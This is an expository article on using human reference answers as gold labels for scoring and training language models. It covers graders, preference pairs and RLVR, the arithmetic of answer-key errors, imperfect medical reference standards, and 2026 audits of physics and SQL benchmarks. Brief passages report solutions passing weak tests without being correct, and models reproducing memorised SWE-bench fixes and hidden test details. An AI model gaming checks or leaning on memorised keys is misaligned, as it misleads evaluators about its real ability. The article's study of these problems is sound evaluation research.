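# Human reference answers as gold labels when the model may be better than the reference

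## What reference answers are used for, and what is assumed about them

A reference answer is an official or expert answer that comes with a task and that people or programs use to score other answers. Examples include the solution to a mathematics problem, a professional's German translation of an English sentence, and a physician's reply to a clinical question. Developers use reference answers to test and train language models. They mostly treat the reference as true, or as the best answer available, and give the model credit for agreeing with it. This works as long as the people who write the references are more reliable than the models. It fails when the model is right and the reference is wrong, or when both answers are acceptable and the model's is better. Both happen in practice, because wrong references are common in hard benchmarks and models now beat some expert answers in open-ended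 work.

### Terms

A gold label is a label that its users treat as true without further checking. If a quiz dataset lists "Canberra" as the capital of Australia and a program marks every other reply wrong, "Canberra" is a gold label. That label is correct, but any label treated this way is gold, however it was produced. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) traces how the gold labels were produced for one benchmark, in which the task is to mark personal information such as names and phone numbers in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators labelled almost every text. Where they disagreed and there was no third pass, the production pipeline kept the first annotator's version 98.7% of the time, through a default that no released description mentions. Expert reviewers then labelled a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch, and their labels differed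 from the gold on 22.0% of them. Calling that a 22% error rate would be too strong, because Kulshreshtha and colleagues regard both versions as defensible. The original annotators mostly disagreed about where an item begins and ends, for example whether a title belongs to a name. Still, anyone who scored a system on this benchmark would have treated one of two defensible versions as the truth.

An answer key is a set of reference answers to questions that each have one correct final answer, such as 102 for "What is 17 × 6?". A reference text is a reference answer to a task with many acceptable answers, such as a translation, a summary or a report. A grader compares an answer with the reference. It can be a rule that checks whether two numbers are equal, a test suite that runs a piece of code, a person, or a language model, which is then called an LLM judge. An LLM judge should accept "one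 hundred and two" as correct when the key has "102", but a crude rule would not.

The policy is the model being trained. For example, it could be a chatbot that gets 17 × 6 right in six attempts out of ten, a rate that training is meant to raise. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking one as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model replies. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check for recent changes. The second reply is labelled "preferred". A reward model learns to score answers, usually from many such pairs, and the policy then learns to produce answers that score higher. After training on the PRISM pair, the reward model should score the Ramaphosa reply above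 the Zuma one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives the policy a fixed reward when a deterministic function verifies its answer, and no reward otherwise. In the arithmetic example, "102" receives the reward and "112" receives none.

### Four uses and their assumptions

The simplest use of a reference is as an answer key. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary reward as R(q, r), a function of a question and a response, and the reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt stands for "ground truth". In the simplest version, given in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward for an answer y is 1 if y is equivalent to the reference y* and 0 if it is not. This formula depends on the truth only through y*, so the reference must be correct, but it need not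 be elegant or well explained, since only the final answer counts.

Research on graders tends to assume that the reference answers are correct and to look for mistakes in how graders compare other answers with them. Yan and colleagues tested graders on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. A widely used rule-based checker judged 67% of them correctly, with 86% on numbers and 52% on free text, where random guessing would score 50%. The best LLM judge reached 96%. Those figures measure how well a grader applies the key, so a grader with a perfect score would still reproduce every mistake in the key. Such mistakes are easy to overlook. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes RLVR as "ground-truth verification" and gives only one failure mode, a solution that passes the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests. It does not mention the opposite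 case, in which a correct solution fails because the key is wrong.

A reference can also help a grader, who reads it alongside the answer before reaching a verdict. The requirement is looser here, because a flawed reference does no harm if the grader notices the flaw and sets it aside. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of how translation metrics respond to damaged references, defines a robust metric as one that uses the context a reference supplies and discounts any part that is corrupt. But a reference helps graders most on questions they could not have answered themselves, where they are also least able to spot a mistake in it. So the reference has to be correct at least wherever the grader cannot check it.

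Third, a reference answer can serve as the preferred answer in a preference pair. In the standard procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, annotators compare two model outputs. A developer who has expert answers can skip the annotators by pairing each expert answer with a model's answer and labelling the expert's as better. The usual statistical model of such data, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which raises the score of the answer labelled "better" relative to the other.

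Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so the absolute quality of the reference doesn't matter. The label is wrong if the model's answer is even slightly better than an excellent expert reference, while a mediocre reference still gives a correct label if the model's answer is poor. This use requires the reference to be at least as good as every answer it is paired with, which is a much stronger condition than being correct. Labels that were right when the rejected answers came from a weak model may be wrong when a developer repeats the recipe with a strong one.

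Finally, a reference can serve as a comparator, judged blind alongside the model's output. The annual WMT campaigns, in which research groups submit machine translation systems, use references this way when annotators mark errors in the human reference just as they do in the systems' output. *TalkTag* (2026), on software that annotates grammatical errors in transcribed speech, applies the same idea to disagreements between the gold reference and the model. A reviewer sees the original utterance and the candidate annotations without knowing which source each came from, and marks each annotation as correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. The reference need not be correct or better than the model, because the judge is free to rate it lower. The comparison depends instead on the judge, who must be able to recognise the better answer without being able to guess its source.

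### False references and inferior references

Discussions of bad references often conflate two failures. One is that the reference is false. Kim and colleagues create such references for their benchmark, for example by changing "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" to "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited" in a reference translation. The altered sentence is fluent, but a translation that names the right painter no longer matches it. The equivalent in an answer key is a key error, which is an item whose reference answer is wrong or whose question does not determine an answer, such as a geometry problem that omits a necessary length.

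The other failure occurs when the reference is acceptable but the model's answer is better. Suppose a council announces that a bridge will close for repairs from 3 to 9 May. An expert summarises this as "The bridge will close for repairs in May", and a model writes "The bridge will close for repairs from 3 to 9 May". The expert's sentence is true, but most people who drive over the bridge would prefer the model's. A grader that rewards resemblance to the expert's summary would mark the model down for including the dates.

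False and inferior references need different remedies. A false reference can be corrected, but an inferior one has no errors to fix, so someone has to write a better one, which the next model may also beat. When a question has a single final answer, the reference answer may be false, but it can't be correct and still inferior to another correct answer. Reference texts can have either problem.

Data from WMT suggest that a human reference with fewer errors does not always rank higher against other translations. For each human reference in campaigns from 2022 to 2024, Kim and colleagues recorded the share of segments with at least one annotated error and the reference's rank among all the translations in the campaign. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86.2% of its segments and still ranked first of 13. The English–Spanish reference of 2024 had errors in only 18.6% but ranked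 eighth of 15. The Chinese–English reference of 2023 had errors in 86.7% and ranked twelfth of 16.

These percentages are hard to compare across years because raters, guidelines and subject matter changed. The English–Chinese data also have three annotations where other sets have one, so errors are more likely to be found. And an annotated error may be a lapse of style, which makes a reference worse but not false. The ranks are easier to interpret because they compare translations within one campaign. A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024.

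Reiter (2026) concludes in *NLG Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, that comparing a text with a human-written reference makes no sense if the text is expected to be better than human. That seems right for scores that measure resemblance to the reference, but it is too broad as a claim about all comparison, because a blind comparison with the human text is how one would find out whether the text is in fact better.

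### The case of Go

In most language tasks, someone has to judge whether a model has beaten the expert. In the board game Go, an older case, the rules determine who has won, whatever experts think of the moves. Early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals (DeepMind, 2017). In this kind of training, the program learns to match the human's move in each position, which is treated as the correct answer.

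AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started from random play and learned from games against itself. To find out what the human examples had been worth, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from the KGS server. They then tested how often each network's top choice coincided with the move a professional had played:

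| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

The human-trained network agreed with experts more than the other two did, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The larger network later won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human data and kept some hand-designed features, so human examples were not the only difference between the two.

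The professional moves were still useful as a standard. The self-taught networks agreed with them about half the time, and the larger and stronger of the two agreed more often than the smaller. Human examples also gave the imitating network a better start. A departure from a professional's move is not always an improvement, since a position may offer several good moves. But grading the three networks by their agreement with professional moves would have ranked them in the wrong order, and only the games revealed the error. Silver and colleagues had warned that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to replicate it.

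A translation or a medical report has no final score, so researchers have to build an equivalent check of how good the reference must be, relative to the model, for a given use. If the reference serves as a key, the check compares the share of wrong entries with the share of questions the model gets wrong. If it serves as an aid, the check measures whether graders reach more accurate verdicts with the reference than without it. If it is part of a preference pair, the check measures how often blind judges prefer the reference to the answers paired with it. A reference used as a comparator has no such threshold to meet, so researchers need to test the accuracy of the judges instead.

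## How errors in an answer key distort scores and rankings

Wrong entries in an answer key can raise or lower a model's score, or put two models in the wrong order. The effect depends on how many entries are wrong and how the models answer those questions.

### The measured score

Suppose that a share e of a test's questions have key errors, and that the grader applies the key perfectly. On the sound questions, which make up the remaining 1 − e, a model answers correctly with probability a and gets the mark. On a question with a key error, it gets the mark only if it gives the key's own wrong answer, which happens with probability c. Its measured accuracy m is therefore

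m = (1 − e)a + ec

Subtracting a from both sides gives m − a = e(c − a). Key errors lower a model's score if c is below a, and raise it if c is above a. A model that answers every faulty question correctly gets no marks on those questions, so c = 0.

Consider a test of 1,000 questions with e = 0.10, so that 900 questions are sound and 100 have key errors:

| Model | a | c | Marks on sound questions | Marks on key errors | Measured accuracy |
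|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | 855 | 0 | 85.5% |
| B | 0.88 | 0.8 | 792 | 80 | 87.2% |

Model A scores 7 points higher than model B on the questions where the key is correct, but B finishes 1.7 points ahead overall because it matches 80 of the key's 100 wrong answers.

In general, if A is the better model on sound questions, B overtakes it when

e(c_B − c_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B)

The left side is what B gains by matching the key's mistakes more often, and the right side is what it loses on questions where the key is correct. At e = 0.10, B needs a lead of 9 points in c to make up for each point it trails in a. Here it trails by 7 points, so it needs a lead of 63 points in c, and it has 80. Since c cannot differ by more than 1 (100 points) between two models, the ranking cannot reverse when the true gap exceeds e/(1 − e). That limit is about 1 point if 1% of the key is wrong, 5.3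 points at 5% and 11.1 points at 10%.

### Why the problem grows with ability

A model's apparent mistakes are its real mistakes on sound questions plus the key errors on which it does not match the key. As models improve, the real mistakes become rarer but the key errors stay. With 1,000 questions, e = 0.10 and c = 0, the count is:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Real mistakes | Answers marked wrong because of key errors | Key errors' share of apparent mistakes |
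|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The key is nearly useless for studying the strongest model's failures, but someone who reads only the weak model's failures may reasonably conclude that it is good enough, because most of those are real mistakes. The key's errors also hide progress. A model whose true accuracy improves from 0.95 to 0.99 makes 80% fewer real mistakes, yet its measured error rate only falls from 14.5% to 10.9%. In an extreme case from physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 148 of 152 audited failures to the benchmark or its grader.

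With c = 0, even a perfect model scores only 1 − e, which is 90% in this example, where a tenth of the key is wrong. A higher score is a warning sign, because a model that scores 94% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 40% of the faulty questions.

The same arithmetic affects benchmarks that developers make harder by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. If a developer filtered the 1,000 questions above with the 0.95 model, 145 would remain and 69% of them would have key errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a project in which people had relabelled all 50,000 validation images. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the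 main group got wrong. Only 11% of this last set were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind of hard image a developer would hope to find. The new labels can also be wrong. A second relabelling project agreed with the first on whether the original label was right for 86% of the images, though it found a higher share of wrong labels, 69%, among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

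Guo also rescored the classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built by this kind of filtering. About half of the best classifier's apparent errors (51%) were on images where the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Adding the correct answers to the accepted ones raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this still gave credit for matching wrong labels. When Guo accepted only classes that people had found in the image, and excluded images that contained no ImageNet class, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers originally marked wrong, 26% became right, while 13% of those marked right became wrong because they named objects that were not in the image. So a score that barely changes after correction does not show that the original key was sound, and adding missing answers without removing wrong ones can overstate a model's ability.

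### Random and correlated errors

If c is the same for all models, it cancels when we subtract one score from another, leaving m_A − m_B = (1 − e)(a_A − a_B). The gap between the two models therefore shrinks, but their order stays the same.

Key errors that are unrelated to the models' answers come close to this case. In a four-option test, for example, a software fault might put a random wrong option in the key for 10% of the questions. If models are as accurate on these questions as on the others, a model matches a faulty entry only when it answers wrongly and picks the same one of the three wrong options, so c = (1 − a)/3. This gives 4% for B, the weaker model, and 1.7% for A, a difference far too small to change the ranking. A would score 85.7% and B 79.6%, so the gap would shrink from 7 points to about 6. The order would flip only if more than three quarters of the key were wrong.

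*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for classifiers. It assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class, and that within each class the right label is more common than any single wrong one. Under these conditions, a perfect classifier has the highest expected score, 1 minus the share of wrong labels. The theorem does not guarantee that the better of two imperfect classifiers will score higher. If labels are much less reliable for some classes than for others, mistakes on the less reliable classes lower the score less, so a worse classifier can score higher if its mistakes fall there.

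A finite test can rank models in the wrong order even when errors in the key leave the order of their expected scores unchanged. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy labels, a measured score can exceed its expected value by up to 4.8 points at 99% confidence. Random key errors make misranking more likely because they shrink the gaps between models' expected scores.

It is often unrealistic to assume that errors in an answer key depend only on the true class. People tend to make mistakes on particular questions, such as those where a tempting shortcut gives a wrong answer, and a model may take the same shortcut. When the key's errors match one model's answers more often than another's, the worse model can rank higher.

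Many solvers can reach the same wrong answer to a problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports 48 runs by 16 model configurations on each problem in a test of environmental-science calculations. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. The test's answer key came from a textbook where possible, but a key built by majority vote would have contained the error. It would have marked those 27 runs correct and any run with the right value wrong.

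*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models gave the same wrong answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this overlap. Because the study treats the official key as correct, two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question count as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

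In the same study, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's imperfect answers as the key and rescored the other models. Models less accurate than the key's source scored too high, especially those from the same company, because they often shared its mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because they got no credit for being right where the source was wrong. Any sole source of a key, whether a model or a human expert, would score 100% against it, and no model could score higher.

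A model may have learned to make the same mistakes as the key because it was trained on labels produced by the same process. Guo's data give a rough idea of c in this situation. The median ImageNet classifier predicted the original, wrong label on 47% of wrongly labelled images.

An older study of ImageNet suggests that c can also differ between models in a way that reverses their order. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five crowdworkers check each one. On 1,428 images, a majority agreed on a different label. When 34 models were scored on those images with the original labels, the large network NASNet ranked first and the small ResNet-18 ranked last. With the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest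 that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes.

The image selection probably exaggerates the reversal. The algorithm flagged images on which ResNet-50 disagreed with the label, and it derived the proposed corrections from ResNet-50's predictions. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably also ResNet-18, which has a similar design.

A model that saw the answer key during training can reproduce it even where skill alone would not lead to the same answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this for a benchmark in which models fix bugs in public software and a test suite acts as the key. Some of the tests require details that the task never mentions. For example, one imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI found that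 GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unstated parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. On a test like this, a model can rank higher because it has memorised more of the key, even if it is no better at programming.

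### Rankings that survive bad labels

Even so, correcting labels often leaves a ranking almost unchanged. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors from the full ImageNet test, the order of the 34 networks barely changed, because the images with a clear correction made up only 2.9% of the set. On the part of ImageNet-Hard that Guo rescored, top-ten models moved by at most two places. Kendall's τ, a measure of ranking similarity that equals 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93.

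Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined how much reassurance such results offer, using preference labels instead of an answer key. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so the "majority" view of a pair often depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore restricted the main analysis to the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these, the crowd and expert labels differed in 23.6% of comparisons and named opposite winners in 9.2%, yet both sets of labels ranked the six models identically.

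Neither the experts nor the crowdworkers are a gold standard, so 23.6% is a rate of disagreement, not of error. Still, a large share of labels can change without changing the rank of any of the six models. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while four of the five gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were 2.5 points or more. The other gap was only 0.8 points, and that pair had a 38% chance of swapping places but did not. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples.

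If more models fell within the same range of scores, their scores would be closer together. Jha calculates that switching labellers would displace at least one model with probability 0.86 on a ten-model leaderboard and 0.9997 on a twenty-model one. These extrapolations assume evenly spaced models whose win rates shift independently and roughly follow a normal distribution. Jha could check the method only on six models, where it matched the resampling result. Two neighbours trading places is enough to count as displacement, so the calculation doesn't imply that a twenty-model leaderboard would be scrambled, but it does suggest that the exact order would depend on which labellers the developers hired.

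Averaging protects a ranking but not uses that rely on each label separately, so a stable leaderboard is not evidence that the individual labels behind it are good enough to train on. If a developer trained one reward model on the expert labels and another on the crowd labels, the two models would get opposite labels on about one in eleven of the comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. Jha did not test training but did test another use that relies on individual labels, validating LLM judges against human labels. All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans supplied the labels.

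### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare it with a reference standard, the best available way of telling who has the disease, and report the new test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that treating the reference as free of error can make a new test look either better or worse than it is.

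Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have an infection. The reference test detects 160 of them and never gives a false positive. A new test is perfect, so it detects all 200. The 40 patients whom only the new test detects count as its false positives, so its measured specificity is 800 out of 840, or 95%, when it should be 100%. A second new test misses the same 40 patients as the reference and agrees with it on everyone else. This test appears perfect even though it misses a fifth of infections, so the better test looks worse, as model A did.

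Tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, carry both risks. The usual reference is a search for the parasite itself, which rarely gives false positives but often misses infections. *Serology for visceral leishmaniasis* adds that two tests of the same kind, such as two that detect immune responses, tend to make the same errors, so using one as the reference inflates the measured accuracy of the other.

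If researchers know how accurate the reference is, they can correct for its errors with algebra, provided that the two tests err independently. For an answer key, the equivalent is to solve the formula for a:

a = (m − ec)/(1 − e)

This works only if both c and e are known. Someone who assumed c = 0 for both models in the first example would get the right answer for A, 0.855/0.9 = 95%. For B they would get 0.872/0.9 = 97% instead of the true 88%, so the corrected scores would still wrongly rank B above A.

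Latent class analysis estimates accuracy when no perfect standard exists and the accuracy of the reference is unknown. It treats each patient's true status as an unobserved ("latent") variable with two values, diseased or not. Researchers run several tests on each patient and treat none of them as the truth. The standard version assumes that, among patients with the same true status, an error by one test makes an error by another neither more nor less likely (conditional independence). Researchers then look for the disease rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how often each combination of results occurs.

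A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose a reference, a model and a second expert answer yes/no questions, and each one's accuracy is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. Let p be a rater's accuracy and d = 2p − 1, so that d is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two raters err independently, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their d values. Suppose the reference and the model agree on 81.5% of questions, the reference and the second expert on 78%, and the model and the second expert on 86%. The three products are then 0.63, 0.56 and 0.72. The model's d is √(0.63 × 0.72 / 0.56) = 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%, although it would have scored 81.5% against the reference alone. The same calculation gives 85% for the reference and 90% for the second expert, so the model can be ranked as the most accurate of the three without knowing the correct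 answers.

The result depends heavily on the raters making errors independently. Suppose instead that the reference is 95% accurate and the other two raters are models that are each 80% accurate and always give identical answers. The reference agrees with each model 77% of the time, and the models agree with each other 100% of the time. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for both models and 77% for the reference, because it counts the models' shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

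Researchers can add terms for dependence between tests, but they may not have enough data to estimate them. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses a case with three results per patient. The eight possible combinations of results provide seven independent frequencies, but a model that allows every pair of results to be dependent needs 13 parameters. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions. In a study of tests for campylobacter, a bacterial gut infection, Asselineau, Perez and colleagues report in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that different assumptions about dependence can lead to inconsistent estimates of accuracy. Another assumption, as *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out, is that all the tests detect the same condition. For answers to an open-ended question, this would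 fail if one rater judged accuracy and another judged style. Researchers could instead retest only the patients on whom two tests disagree, but *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that this gives biased estimates.

AI researchers use a method called Dawid–Skene to combine the labels of several annotators. *STABLEVAL* (2026) applied it to MT-Bench, a set of model answers on which pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time. When some annotators were left out, the Dawid–Skene rankings of six systems were more stable than rankings by majority vote. However, a stable ranking can still be wrong if the annotators share a bias.

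Independence is especially doubtful when the raters are language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how much LLM judges' mistakes overlap when they choose the better of two answers. Six frontier judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42 on average) as among Google's Gemini judges (0.40). Adding five smaller open-weight judges, whose mistakes overlapped much less with those of the frontier judges, raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.8. For a latent class analysis of an answer key, a weaker rater that makes different mistakes may therefore be more useful than another strong one that makes the same mistakes.

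## What expert audits of answer keys have found

In 2026, several teams had experts re-examine widely used benchmarks, and most of the teams found faults in more than a quarter of the questions. However, the teams did not all define faults the same way, and many of the questions they counted as faulty had correct reference answers.

### Four kinds of fault

The most obvious fault is a wrong reference answer. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts, involves the angles between stars and asks for the ratio of two values of 1 − cos θ. The key gives −√2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. A reviewer for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit led by Yale University, found that the reference solution had the right formula but an error in the final arithmetic. The ratio can't be negative, because 1 − cos θ is never negative.

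Other questions do not give enough information to determine an answer. A question in the PRISM-Physics benchmark about how long an electron takes to reach a detector offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as options, but gives no distance or speed. The answer key lists 33. None of the three options can be justified, so GPT-5.6-Sol's reply that the information was insufficient is more sensible than the key's answer.

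Sometimes the key is right but the grader marks a correct answer wrong. In one problem from PHYBench, another physics benchmark, a rope ties three identical balls together and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the problem asks for the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key gives √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer, but PHYBench's grader, which scores the edit distance between two expressions, gave the model zero.

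Programming benchmarks usually grade answers with a test suite, and the tests may be based on one solution. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real changes to public software. A developer had fixed three problems with the function "nthroot_mod" in a single change. The task describes only one of the three, but the tests check all of them, so models often make the requested repair correctly and still fail.

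Only a wrong reference answer is strictly worse than a correct answer from the model. A question that determines no answer also counts as a key error, but the model has no correct answer to give. In the rope and "nthroot_mod" examples, the human solution is sound, and a more capable expert could not have prevented the failure by writing a better one. The model loses the mark in all four cases, so one cannot tell from a low score which fault is responsible.

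### Physics

The Yale-led audit covered six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and examinations, while HLE-Physics (the physics part of HLE), CMT-Benchmark and CritPt consist of original questions by specialists. All six ask for a definite final answer. The auditors, faculty members and graduate researchers, classified each apparent failure as a model error, a grader error, or a "benchmark error", meaning a defective question or reference. A benchmark error corresponds to a key error.

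| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Key errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 failures out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 56 failures out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
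| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | not known | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 out of 70 | 21 | not known | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

The scores are averages over four attempts at each question, or five for the original CritPt score. On the three benchmarks from public sources, the auditors attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model. Of the other 148, 91 were grader errors and 57 were errors in the answer key, so in most of them the reference was right. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders, account for nearly all the grader errors. HLE-Physics, by contrast, had 86 key errors and only 4 grader errors.

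The audit does not count wrong references separately from ill-posed questions, so it only shows that wrong references caused at most 143 of the 250 failures (57%) reviewed across four benchmarks. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers could only judge its questions, and none of its 21 key errors was found by checking a reference.

A wrong key can also be hard to tell apart from a badly worded question. One UGPhysics item asks whether a mass on a spring can return to its resting position faster with weaker damping than with critical damping, the level at which it settles fastest without overshooting. The key's answer is no. The reviewer judged this wrong, but noted that the question's writer may have meant "without overshoot", in which case the wording is at fault.

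Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 failures. They saw the question, the reference, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review, which may have made them more inclined to side with the model. Two students labelled each of 196 questions and chose the same category for 140 of them (71%). A third student settled the other 56. In 34 of those, the first two disagreed over whether the key or the grader was at fault, and in the other 22, one blamed the model and the other did not. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, it would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures. The conclusion that most failures were not the model's fault is therefore better supported than the split between key and grader errors.

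Specialists reviewed questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt whether or not a model had failed them. Under the audit protocol, they were to sketch their own approach before reading any reference solution. They repaired flawed questions where possible instead of dropping them, and kept 49 of 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 54 of 56 in CritPt. One repaired question, about the energy of a system of interacting spins, had not specified which of two conventions it used for writing the spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the reviewer added the missing definition.

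CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence that flawed materials lowered the score, because the auditors used the same grader before and after the repairs. Some of the gain may still come from clearer questions rather than a better key. The rise on CritPt is harder to explain. Before the reviewers repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they examined, compared with the published 32.3% on all 70. The audit attributes most of this gap to differences in evaluation, and the reviewers did use their own solutions as the key. But they didn't have the official answers, so they could not tell whether the official grader was strict or the official key was wrong. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, but the corrections and the judge were different from the audit's.

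Some model answers that disagreed with the reference were real mistakes. In all four attempts at one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

### Database queries

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the model's query and an annotator's reference query on the same database and compares the results. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two such benchmarks. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, two of the four authors independently checked each flag, and all four discussed any disagreement. They found faults in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of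 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow.

Of the 263 faulty BIRD items, 78 involved ambiguity. In the other 185 (70%), either the reference query or the background knowledge supplied with the question was wrong. One annotator, for example, took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten. A reference query in Spider 2.0-Snow swaps latitude and longitude, so it retrieves weather from northern Ukraine when the question asks about a point in the Persian Gulf.

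To see how such errors affect scores, the team randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and tested 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. Twelve systems improved. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The original leader fell to seventh, and systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

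Besides replacing wrong answers, the corrections changed the wording of 19 questions and the background knowledge for 17, and added data to the database for 6 so that wrong queries could no longer return the right result by luck. A higher score may therefore partly reflect clearer instructions. But Jin and Zhu identify 12 questions on which CHESS went from being marked wrong to being marked right after only the reference query changed. In 11 of them, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference query, so these are clear cases in which the model was right and the human reference was wrong.

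By contrast, SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52% under the new key. On two questions, both the model and the annotator had failed to remove duplicates when counting, so the model had received credit under the old key but lost it when the key changed.

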